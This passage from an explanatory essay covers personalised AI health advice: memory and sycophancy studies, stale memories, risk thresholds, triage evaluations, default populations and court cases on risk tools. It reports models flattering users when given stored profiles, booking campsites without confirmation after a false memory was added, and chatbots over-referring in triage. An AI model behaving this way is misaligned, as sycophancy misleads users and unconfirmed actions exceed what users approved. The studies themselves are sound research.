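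Their attempt to fix the problem is more informative. They compared giving several models every memory with giving them only memories very similar in meaning to the question.

| Type of failure | All memories | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant memory affected the answer | 50% | 0% |
| The answer gave in to a stored belief | 88% | 14% |
| The answer missed a useful memory, wholly or in part | 20% | 97% |

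The strict filter almost eliminated personalisation. Having another model choose the memories was less drastic. It reduced the first kind of failure to 31% and raised the third to 27%, but hardly changed how often models gave in to a user's beliefs.

Data from real users provide similar evidence. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how often the models found no fault with that person, and how much this changed when the models were given either a student's full conversations or a short profile drawn from them.

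| Model | No fault found, without history | Change with full conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the short profile increased flattery much more than the conversations it came from did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than plain chat history did, and that extracting memories contributed substantially. A summary may keep a user's opinions but omit the doubts and corrections that surrounded them.

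Jain and colleagues studied everyday conflicts, not medical advice. Still, the same tendency would be dangerous if the man in Spain had often told his assistant that he has a strong heart. The assistant might then accept his claim that he differs from the average smoker, even with no data on people like him. GPT-5.1's results suggest that this kind of flattery is avoidable.

### Notes that are out of date or were never true

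A stored fact can also be wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, a 2026 paper on personal assistants, describes an assistant that suggested audiobooks narrated by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked about a passport, but the memory system recorded it as the user's preference. The researchers also tested a case in which an assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically and the user had never accepted. With the original memories, three models asked for confirmation. When the researchers added only the suggestion to the memories, all three went ahead with the booking.

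Other notes are true when the assistant stores them and become false later. Suppose the man in Spain quit smoking two years ago and has since started again, but his assistant still lists him as a non-smoker. If smoking doubles his risk, the assistant will tell him his risk is about 3%, which is below the 5% threshold for considering treatment, instead of 5.9%. Without the note, the assistant would have had to ask him whether he smokes.

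An outdated note can be worse than none. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this with a reliable tool that always supplies the current fact, so any loss of accuracy must come from following the old note. But assistants also shouldn't be too quick to discard what they know about a user. *STALE* (2026), which introduces 400 test cases on outdated memories, warns that incorrect updates could make an assistant overrule preferences the user still has.

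### Whether this is overfitting

These errors resemble overfitting in some ways. Irrelevant details change the answer, and a longer file of notes contains more of them. The strict filter in PersistBench also resembles the trade-off between bias and variance, since it can't keep out misleading facts about a person without losing useful ones. The closest match is an assistant that infers a lasting trait from one remark, which is too small a sample. For example, it might record an eating disorder after a user mentions skipping lunch.

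Most of the other errors have causes other than overfitting. A chatbot that reads an old note isn't fitting a model to the user's history, and the note isn't wrong by chance. More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, but ten copies of the note would be no more accurate than one. Flattery can get worse as the user repeats a belief. The memories in PS-Bench caused harm even though they were true.

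The usual remedies also work less well here. Shrinkage helps only with chance errors. If the assistant averaged the 3% for a non-smoker with the 5.9% for a smoker, it would tell the man 4.4%, which is still below 5%. It would do better to ask whether he smokes.

### Which facts to use

*Memadapter* (2026) describes a test based on the difference between a memory that is related to a question and one that is valid evidence for the answer. For health advice, a personal fact should be reliable, relevant to the person's risk or to the effects of the advice, and able to change what the assistant recommends. Suppose the assistant has five notes about the man in Spain.

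| Note | Reliable? | Relevant? | Could it change the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He smokes | If he confirmed it recently | Yes | Yes, his risk could fall below 5% if he doesn't |
| He had a heart attack at 47 | Needs confirmation | Yes | Yes, SCORE2 would no longer apply to him |
| He grew up in Romania | Yes | Yes | Only if his risk is close to a threshold |
| He thinks he has a strong heart | Only as a record of his opinion | Barely | No |
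| He supports a football club | Yes | No | No |

His Romanian childhood is a borderline case. The Catalan estimate of 6.7% to 9.8% would lead to the same advice as 5.9%, but if his blood pressure were a little higher, the adjustment could take him past the next treatment threshold, at 10%.

Some facts change the advice without changing the probability of illness. If a statin had once damaged his muscles, his heart risk would be the same but his doctor might choose another drug. Similarly, the diet could harm the girl recovering from anorexia, which is why her history mattered.

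When a fact about the user could change the advice but may be wrong, the assistant should ask about it. Asking also reduces the need to store sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that safety checks based on a profile require companies to read and keep more personal data, and they suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device. For the man in Spain, asking whether he still smokes and whether he has ever had heart trouble would probably help more than a long file of notes.

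## How much caution to apply, and on whose behalf

Up-to-date facts about the smoking and heart health of the man in Spain would only improve the estimate of his risk. He asked whether that risk calls for treatment, which also depends on how bad it would be for him to take a tablet he doesn't need or go without one he does.

### Where the action threshold comes from

Suppose someone with chest pain asks an assistant whether to go to the emergency room. Let *p* be the probability that the pain is an emergency. A needless visit costs the person *H*, which covers the bill, the lost hours and the worry. A necessary visit leaves them better off by *B* than if they had stayed at home. On average, going is better than staying when

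*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*,

and solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If a visit costs someone four times as much, perhaps because they would lose a day's pay, *H* is 4 and the threshold is 4/23, or about 17%. This assumes *B* stays at 19. If the extra cost also reduces the benefit of a necessary visit, *B* falls to 16 and the threshold is 20%. If both people have a 10% chance of an emergency, the assistant should tell the first to go and the second to wait or find a cheaper way to get checked, even if their symptoms and reference class are the same.

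The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out a fuller version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for cases in which the doctor can also order a test. It has two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. For a chatbot, a follow-up question can serve as a test that takes very little effort.

Preventive drugs need a slightly different formula, because the patient doesn't yet have the illness that the drug is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive one that includes the patient's own values. Let *M* be the risk without treatment, *r* the share of that risk that the drug removes, and *h* the harm of treatment. Let *v* be how much the patient minds that harm compared with the illness. Treatment is worthwhile when

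*M* > *vh* / *r*.

Suppose a statin removes a quarter of the man's risk, and ten years of tablets and side effects are as bad for most people as a 1.25% chance of a heart attack. With *v* at 1, his threshold is 5%, and his Spanish risk of 5.9% is high enough to treat. If he minds tablets twice as much as most people, his threshold is 10% and he should decline. The rough Catalan estimate for men with his history, 6.7% to 9.8%, leads to the same advice in both cases. In this example, his feelings about tablets affect the advice more than the correction for where he grew up.

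These formulas compare averages, so they assume that the person is neutral about risk, which many people aren't. In the first example, going to the emergency room means a loss of 1 whatever happens, while staying at home means a loss of 20 in an emergency and none otherwise. If the probability of an emergency is 3%, the average loss from staying is only 0.6, but a cautious person may still prefer the certain loss of 1. Someone who gives the worst outcome twice the weight that its probability warrants would go at any probability above 2.5%. Risk aversion may instead favour waiting if the treatment is an operation that could kill the patient.

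### Small benefits for many people

A health service that sets one threshold for everyone may judge a treatment differently from a patient. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that does a lot of good for a population may offer little to each person who takes part. If a million men with a risk of 5.9% took a statin that cut that risk by a quarter, they would have about 14,750 fewer heart attacks and strokes over ten years. But each man's risk would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points, and for about 985 of every 1,000, taking the tablets for ten years would not change whether they had a heart attack or stroke.

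Rose also pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Suppose 900,000 people have a 4% risk of a heart attack and 100,000 have a 20% risk. The first group will have 36,000 heart attacks and the second 20,000, so a service that treats only people above 10% can't prevent most of them. A service that is judged by the number of heart attacks has a reason to lower the threshold.

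That reason is weaker than it looks, because a treatment that leaves each person worse off also leaves the group worse off. With the burdens assumed above, treating the 900,000 would prevent 9,000 events but impose burdens as bad as 11,250 events, so each person would be slightly worse off. When a treatment does help each person a little, the patient and the health service can agree on it, and the paradox only explains why patients may not feel very motivated.

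The two interests diverge when one person's choice affects other people. Vaccination protects others, and a needless visit to an emergency room makes others wait longer. One doctor who errs on the side of caution can ignore the effect on queues, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If extra caution sent one in every 1,000 of them to an emergency room needlessly, that would add more than 230,000 visits a week.

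### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk may depend on whom a system acts for, even when no one's choice affects anyone else. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. The system could stand in for its user, for whoever would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control the behaviour of many copies at once.

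Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral system would always choose it. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue instead, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. The case for the certain rescue seems even stronger if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the gamble would still save slightly more lives on average (1.02).

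Suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, with the original 50% chance. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma calculates that the chance of saving fewer than 100 is under 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). The first policy then looks unreasonable because it almost guarantees that more people will die. Thoma concludes that a system acting for its designers should be risk neutral in each case, while one acting for its users should sometimes be risk averse.

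The number of repetitions needed for the gamble to reliably beat the certain option depends on how much better the gamble is on average. With the 34% chance, a designer who gambled 100 times would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the certain option would save. Even after 10,000 rescues, the chance of doing worse than the certain option would be about 8%.

The argument also assumes, as Thoma states openly, that the outcomes are independent. But copies of one program may all make the same mistake. If the centre's software misjudges how long people survive in a burning building, for instance, it will do so at every fire. The table shows how much this matters for 100 rescues with the 50% gamble.

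| Policy | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue every time | 100 | 0% |
| Gamble, with independent outcomes | 150 | 0.04% |
| Gamble, with a 10% chance that a shared error ruins every attempt | 150 | 10% |
| Gamble, with one shared error deciding every outcome | 150 | 50% |

(In the third row, each attempt has about a 56% chance of success if the error doesn't occur, which keeps the overall chance at 50%.) In the last row, the designer saves either 300 people or nobody. This is the original choice with a hundred times as much at stake, and repetition doesn't make it safer. A designer can still defend risk neutrality by pointing to the higher average, but can no longer claim that the gamble is almost sure to turn out better.

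Shared errors are a realistic worry for decision aids. If the Spanish version of SCORE2 underestimates the risk for one man from Romania, it probably does so for many others like him, and their bad outcomes won't cancel out.

Thoma doesn't claim that either perspective is always right. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, which is a reason to let users decide, perhaps through adjustable risk settings. Users may also feel responsible for what their system does and have to live with the results. But designers decide thousands of cases at once, and a policy that respects individual caution can predictably lead to more deaths.

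Acting on the user's behalf seems easier to justify for health advice than for rescues. A rescue centre chooses between strangers, and lives saved at one accident can make up for lives lost at another if every life counts equally. A cautious patient who has a heart attack after following risk-neutral advice gains nothing from other users' better luck. The aggregate argument does apply within one life, though. Someone who asks about every minor headache for thirty years will bear the whole burden of excessive caution and can reasonably accept a small risk each time, as long as no single mistake would be catastrophic.

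### Everyone who might send the same message

Thinking about many cases can also lead to more caution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage or the benefit to everyone else is large.

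The passage is mainly about misuse, and its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

The same reasoning applies when some of the people asking are themselves at risk. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to lose weight, and ten of them are recovering from an eating disorder. Advice to count calories and weigh oneself every day helps each of the other 990 by 1 unit and harms each of the ten by 200, for a total of 990 − 2,000, or −1,010. If the assistant instead recommends regular meals and more walking, and this helps each of the 990 by 0.8 units without harming the ten, the total is +792. Each of the 990 gets only 0.2 units less benefit, and the assistant still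 answers the question.

Thoma and Anthropic both judge a policy by its total results, but their arguments seem to point in opposite directions because they correct different mistakes. In the rescue case, the individual decision-maker gives extra weight to the bad outcome. Over many such decisions the good average becomes reliable, and that caution makes the total result worse. In the case of the many senders, someone who pictures only the typical user gives no weight to a rare and severe harm. If one sender in 1,000 would do harm, there is a 63% chance that a group of 1,000 senders includes at least one such person, and for 10,000 senders it is nearly certain.

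It also matters who bears the harm. The victims of a poisonous gas haven't agreed to the risk, whereas a patient who decides against a tablet mostly risks his own health. Anthropic treats consent as relevant and wants Claude to respect people's right to make dangerous choices within their own lives. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude needn't act as if it were the only safeguard against misuse. The many-senders exercise therefore doesn't justify sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

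An assistant can also sometimes find out how the senders differ. It can ask whether a user has ever had an eating disorder and give different advice to those who have and those who haven't, whereas no one at the rescue centre can tell in advance whether the gamble will succeed. The assistant needs a single policy for all 1,000 senders only if it can't ask or can't rely on the answer.

### Matching the user's attitude to risk

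When the assistant does know who is asking, it could try to copy that person's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, examines this idea and describes two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should reproduce the user's risk attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good results, so its developers should set its risk attitude or limit it tightly.

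In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable one takes no reservations, and each has a 50% chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would send Kate to the fashionable restaurant, against her own choice.

People like Kate are common. In one set of lottery experiments that the report cites, 56–81% of participants were risk averse and only 13–29% were risk neutral. A risk-neutral assistant would therefore often recommend options its users wouldn't have chosen. But copying users' caution can also leave them worse off. People who always pick the safest investment will probably have much less money at retirement, which is why financial advisers tend to offer packages put together by experts.

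Whether an assistant should defer to the user may depend on why the user dislikes risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who secretly gambles with a cautious client's savings and happens to win. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for making money, they have lost nothing. If they also cared about avoiding such a gamble, the adviser has taken something from them even though the bet paid off. In medicine, some patients want whatever gives them the best chance of a long life, while others would find it hard to live with an untreated risk, however small.

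The report compares proxies to lawyers and personal assistants, who speak for their clients, and notes that doctors don't have this role. A health chatbot is more like a doctor. The report is mainly about systems that act with little supervision, while a chatbot usually leaves the action to the user, which makes the problem easier. The assistant can tell the man in Spain that his risk is probably a little above 6%, that guidelines suggest considering treatment from 5%, and that someone who strongly dislikes daily tablets could reasonably wait. He can then apply his own attitude, so the assistant doesn't have to model it.

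This won't work for someone with chest pain at three in the morning who needs a plain instruction. The assistant also can't easily measure that person's attitude to risk beforehand. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict real choices well, and that different ways of measuring risk aversion give inconsistent results. A detailed risk profile based on a few answers would probably be overfitted.

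For such cases, Thoma mentions the principle of adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This is attractive when the choice is between an evening wasted on a needless emergency visit and a possible death. But the principle doesn't settle how bad a needless visit would be. It may leave an uninsured person with a debt that takes years to repay, which makes it less obvious which outcome is the worst one to guard against. Asking the person about these consequences would help more than guessing how they feel about risk.

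### Whether chatbots are too cautious

Users may not get the level of caution that designers intend. Wong's experiment suggested that a model's threshold for emergency care can change with the language of the question. The best-known test of whether chatbots are too cautious overall found errors of both too much and too little caution.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency, or *triage*. They wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The researchers collected 960 responses by presenting each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance,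 and whether someone played down the symptoms.

In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but often failed to send patients with worsening asthma to the emergency room. It was also too cautious with minor problems. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it advised 64% of patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as make a doctor's appointment. It didn't send any patient without an emergency to the emergency room.

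Its warnings about suicide had a different fault. A crisis-line banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for those who described how they would harm themselves. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the system ranked the cases in the wrong order.

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required a verdict after one message. The researchers had told the chatbot to choose one of four letters even if it would normally have asked for more information.

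A partial retest supports some of this criticism. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, to 16 versions each of four cases. Two cases were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot made 28 of its errors on the asthma cases and only five on the ketoacidosis cases. The researchers then gave one version of each case to six other models, in four formats.

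| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with reasons | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

All the "errors" in the 50% row were answers that two of the six models, acting as judges, had classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to get medical help the same day, and to go to the emergency room if a blood test was high or the symptoms returned. The scoring had no category for such conditional advice. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers thought the less urgent category was appropriate for the two emergency cases in the sample.

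This is good evidence that the 52% is not a stable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the retest did not include, and one doctor's opinion isn't enough to overturn the judgement of the original three. Some patients will also not follow the conditional part of the advice, for example because they can't test their blood.

Excess caution is much clearer in mental health cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented cases, divided equally between four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated only 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%). Of their 786 errors at all levels, 763 (97%) were too urgent. The scale doesn't explain this imbalance, since it leaves equal room for errors in both directions. Disagreement among clinicians doesn't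 easily explain it either. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the standard.

We still can't conclude from the test that the chatbots' thresholds were wrong. If missing a psychiatric emergency is much worse than a needless assessment, a good adviser should err more often on the side of caution. Some of the 763 errors may have been worth making to miss so few emergencies. But the chatbots correctly classified only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, which suggests that they were also poor at distinguishing moderate from high urgency.

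The balance of harm also depends on how many users have an emergency, and these tests include far more emergencies than everyday use probably does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people who ask about symptoms have an emergency and the others need only rest. At the error rates in the ChatGPT Health study, the chatbot would underrate 52 emergencies and needlessly advise about 6,300 people to see a doctor or take some similar step. The underrated emergencies would do more harm in total only if each was at least 120 times as bad as one needless appointment. That is easy to believe of untreated ketoacidosis, which can kill, but less obvious for a person with asthma who sees a doctor the next day.

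Making such a chatbot more cautious across the board would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. To reduce both, the chatbot has to get better at telling the cases apart, which often requires more information. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British study in which three chatbots chose the right course of action 56% of the time when researchers gave them the full details of a case. They did so only 44% of the time when members of the public described the same cases in their own words, partly because people left out important facts. A lower threshold for recommending a doctor would protect some of these people, but it would also send many others to one only because the chatbot lacked facts it could have learned by asking one question.

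In OpenAI's own evaluation of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, doctors found that it missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than older models did, and fewer than other doctors did when answering the same questions in writing. It also failed less often to ask for information it needed. But the announcement gives no figure for needless referrals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from sending more people to a doctor.

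## Which population should be the default

Even an assistant that asks good questions sometimes has to answer without the facts it needs, because people skip questions or want a quick estimate. It then has to assume a default population. Designers can set a rule for choosing that population instead of letting the training text determine it.

Suppose the man in Spain sends an assistant his age, measurements and smoking habit but doesn't say where he lives. His phone is in Spain and he writes in Romanian, so the assistant estimates a 70% chance that he lives in Spain and a 30% chance that he lives in Romania and is visiting Spain. SCORE2 gives him a risk of 5.9% if he lives in Spain and 14.0% if he lives in Romania. Suppose also that treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, and that 80% of the assistant's users live in low-risk countries and 20% in very-high-risk ones.

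| Rule | Risk figure | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average of the assistant's users | 7.5% | No treatment |
| Use the population of the place of use | 5.9% | No treatment |
| Weight the populations he may belong to | 8.3% | No treatment |
| Use the plausible population with the highest risk | 14.0% | Treatment |
| Ask him first | 5.9%, once he says he lives in Spain | No treatment |

Four of the rules lead to the same decision here only because he lives in Spain. If he were visiting from Romania, asking would lead to treatment, while the user average, the place of use and the weighted mix would not.

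### The average user and the local population

The argument for using the average user has three steps:

1. The assistant knows nothing that distinguishes this person from its other users.
2. He is therefore like a random draw from those users.
3. The probability for a random draw is the average for the group.

But the first premise is rarely true, and when it is false, the figure depends on facts that have nothing to do with him. If the company became popular in eastern Europe and the share of its users in very-high-risk countries rose from 20% to 55%, his figure would rise from 7.5% to 10.4%, and the assistant would start recommending treatment although nothing about his heart had changed.

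A defender of the user average can reply that it is only a starting point. Suppose the clues in his message are 1.7 times as common among users in very-high-risk countries as among users in low-risk ones. Bayes' rule then raises the chance that he lives in a very-high-risk country from 20% to about 30%. This is a good reply, but adjusting the user average this way turns it into the weighted mix.

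Another argument favors the population of the place where the system is used. Risk depends partly on local conditions such as diet and medical care, and people can check the figure against local registers. A system used in one place should therefore default to the population that lives there. SCORE2 follows this rule by using the country of residence.

If the assistant has to use one country's figure unadjusted, Spain's is the better choice for the man in Spain, because the rough Catalan estimate for him, 6.7% to 9.8%, is closer to the Spanish figure than to the Romanian one. Location is not always a good guide, though, because people move, and where a tourist's phone is reveals little about the tourist's heart health.

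The place of use also matters for practical advice. A visitor from Romania who falls ill in Madrid needs advice that fits Spanish hospitals, even if Romanian data give the better estimate of his risk.

### A weighted mix

The weighted mix follows from ordinary probability theory if three things are true: the man lives in exactly one of the two countries, the 70% and 30% are reasonable given the clues, and each country's figure is right for people like him who live there. His risk is then

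0.7 × 5.9% + 0.3 × 14.0% = 8.3%.

The most serious objection is that this figure, 8.3%, is wrong for everyone who receives it. Of 1,000 men who send the same clues, about 700 have a risk of 5.9% and 300 a risk of 14.0%. The 300 at higher risk go without a treatment that would be worthwhile for them.

However, the assistant can't tell which men those are. About 83 of the 1,000 will have a heart attack or stroke, so 8.3% is calibrated for the group the assistant can recognise. It is also the right figure to compare with the threshold if all 1,000 must get the same advice. The assistant should still say how far apart the two possible figures are, because a man told only "8.3%" wouldn't know that his country of residence could change the advice.

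Even if the weights are guesses, their exact values matter only near the point where the advice changes. The mixed risk reaches 10% only when the chance that he lives in Romania is about 51%, so guessing that chance at 10% or 45% leads to the same advice.

If the assistant instead knows that he lives in Spain and grew up in Romania, he belongs to both groups, and the 70% and 30% no longer describe uncertainty about where he lives. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the same kind of formula for combining groups' opinions and warn that it can't simply be applied to overlapping groups.

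Designers could still use a figure between the two countries' rates, but they would have to base the weights on other migrants' outcomes, as in shrinkage. A 30% weight on the Romanian figure again gives 8.3%, but here designers would choose that weight because it fits the Catalan records.

### Assuming the worst

Some designers may prefer to play safe:

1. A missed heart attack is worse than an unnecessary tablet.
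2. The assistant can't rule out that this man belongs to the higher-risk population.
3. It should therefore advise him as if he did.

The first premise is true, but the threshold already takes it into account. Using the highest risk as well counts the same caution twice.

If a tablet removes a quarter of the risk, a treatment threshold of 10% implies that its burdens are as bad as a 2.5% chance of a heart attack or stroke. Treating all 1,000 men would prevent about 21 events but impose burdens as bad as 25 events, so the men would be worse off on average than if none took it.

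The rule also depends heavily on which populations count as plausible. Designers who divide people finely enough can nearly always find a small, higher-risk group that the user might belong to. Unless they specify how likely the user must be to belong to a group for it to count, the assistant could recommend treatment to almost everyone.

In emergencies, where one mistake can be fatal, a low threshold for action already provides the caution that a defender of the highest-risk rule might want. Suppose someone has chest pain, the chance of an emergency is 3% in one population and 15% in another, and going to hospital is worthwhile above 5%. Weighting the populations at 70% and 30% gives a 6.6% chance, so the assistant should send the person to hospital even without the highest-risk rule. That rule has a better case when nobody can defend even rough weights and the person would rather accept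 a known burden than an unknown chance of disaster. But that preference belongs to the person, so the assistant should present it as a choice if there is time.

"Playing safe" is also ambiguous when the advice affects other people. A parole board that assumes the highest plausible risk protects the public but keeps people in prison who would never have reoffended. The highest-risk rule doesn't justify putting the public's safety ahead of the prisoner's freedom.

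### When to ask

Asking may seem obviously best, but an assistant could ask hundreds of questions about anyone. Decision theorists choose among them by the *value of information*, which is how much better the decision is likely to be with the answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models. Their argument is roughly as follows:

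1. A question helps only if some answer would lead to a better action.
2. Every question costs the user time and effort.
3. The assistant should therefore ask only when the expected improvement is greater than the cost.

Let *V* be the expected value of the best action given what the assistant knows now, and *V*(*y*) its value after the answer *y*. The assistant should ask if

Σ P(*y*) *V*(*y*) − *V* > *c*,

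where *c* is the cost of the question.

Without an answer, the best choice for the man in Spain is no treatment, which we count as zero. If he says he lives in Spain, the advice stays the same. If he says he lives in Romania, a tablet reduces his risk by 3.5 percentage points and its burdens are as bad as a 2.5-point increase in risk, so treatment has a net gain of one point. There is a 30% chance of that answer, so asking gains 0.3 points on average. Asking 1,000 such men would do as much good as preventing three heart attacks or strokes, after subtracting the burdens of treatment. "Do you live in Spain or Romania?" takes a few seconds to answer, so it is clearly worth asking.

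The same question would be useless for a younger man whose risk is 2% in Spain and 4.8% in Romania, because both figures are below 10% and the advice would be the same. If someone's chest pain has a 15% chance of being an emergency in one population and 30% in another, the assistant should send that person to hospital without asking where they grew up. It may still need to know where they are to give the right emergency number.

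Asking whenever the assistant's confidence falls below some level is simpler, but it ignores the consequences of being wrong. An assistant can be very unsure where the younger man lives without needing to know. It can also be 95% sure that a woman isn't pregnant and still have good reason to ask before recommending a drug that could harm a fetus.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. In the diagnosis task, the model had to choose among 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct answer was worth ten times as much as one in the animal guessing game. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. In the game that combined animals and diseases, it scored 14.14 points when the penalty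 was low, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence rule.

This evidence for the rule is encouraging, but the models estimated the probabilities themselves, and Plečko and colleagues found models unreliable on disease rates. A health assistant would do better to take its probabilities from a tested score and use the language model to phrase the question. The method also evaluates each next question on its own, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

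*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that relies less on the model's own knowledge. It uses a graph of medical facts to identify the missing detail that best separates the plausible answers, asks about it, and stops when it finds no further useful question in the graph. This approach helped in controlled tests on two health tasks, which suggests that some bad answers come from incomplete questions rather than poor medical knowledge. The tests did not involve real users, who may answer less helpfully.

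An assistant that asks the man questions still needs a fallback rule, because he may not reply and he can't supply a statistic that nobody has collected. He knows where he grew up, but not how often men with his history have heart attacks. The weighted mix is a natural fallback because the assistant already needs the weights to work out whether a question is worth asking.

### What courts and the EU require

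Courts have already dealt with tools that may be based on the wrong population. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge violated his rights by considering his COMPAS scores at sentencing, partly because the company keeps its formula secret and partly because the scores come from group data.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores, but not as the deciding factor. It also required any presentence report containing the scores to include written warnings. One is that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and that no one had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Another is that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

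The court had good reason to want a local check of COMPAS. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found it reliable overall, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

A judge still can't tell from the warning whether the national sample makes a Wisconsin defendant's risk look too high or too low, or by how much. Katherine Freeman describes the safeguards as "only a series of warning labels."

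Canada's highest court went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no study had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

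The majority ruled that the service had broken this law. Ewert had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check the tools, not that the tools were inaccurate. The evidence for that failure was strong. The service had known about the concerns for years, had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, and could have studied these five as well.

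This makes the institution that relies on the tool responsible for checking it, which seems right because a prisoner can't run a validation study, just as the man in Spain can't count heart attacks among migrants. The court also recognised that an unchecked tool might overestimate risk, which could mean harsher conditions or a needless denial of parole, or underestimate it, which could endanger the public.

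The court's reasoning about predictive strength is less satisfactory. The government argued that such scores predict well or badly but aren't "accurate" or "inaccurate". The court replied that the service should then use scores that predict strongly. But a tool that ranks Indigenous prisoners well can still be badly calibrated for them, so a study of predictive strength could miss the error that most concerned the court.

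Two judges dissented from the ruling because they thought the law required only accurate records of test scores, not research into the tests. All the judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The court's summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), adds that he would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision about him.

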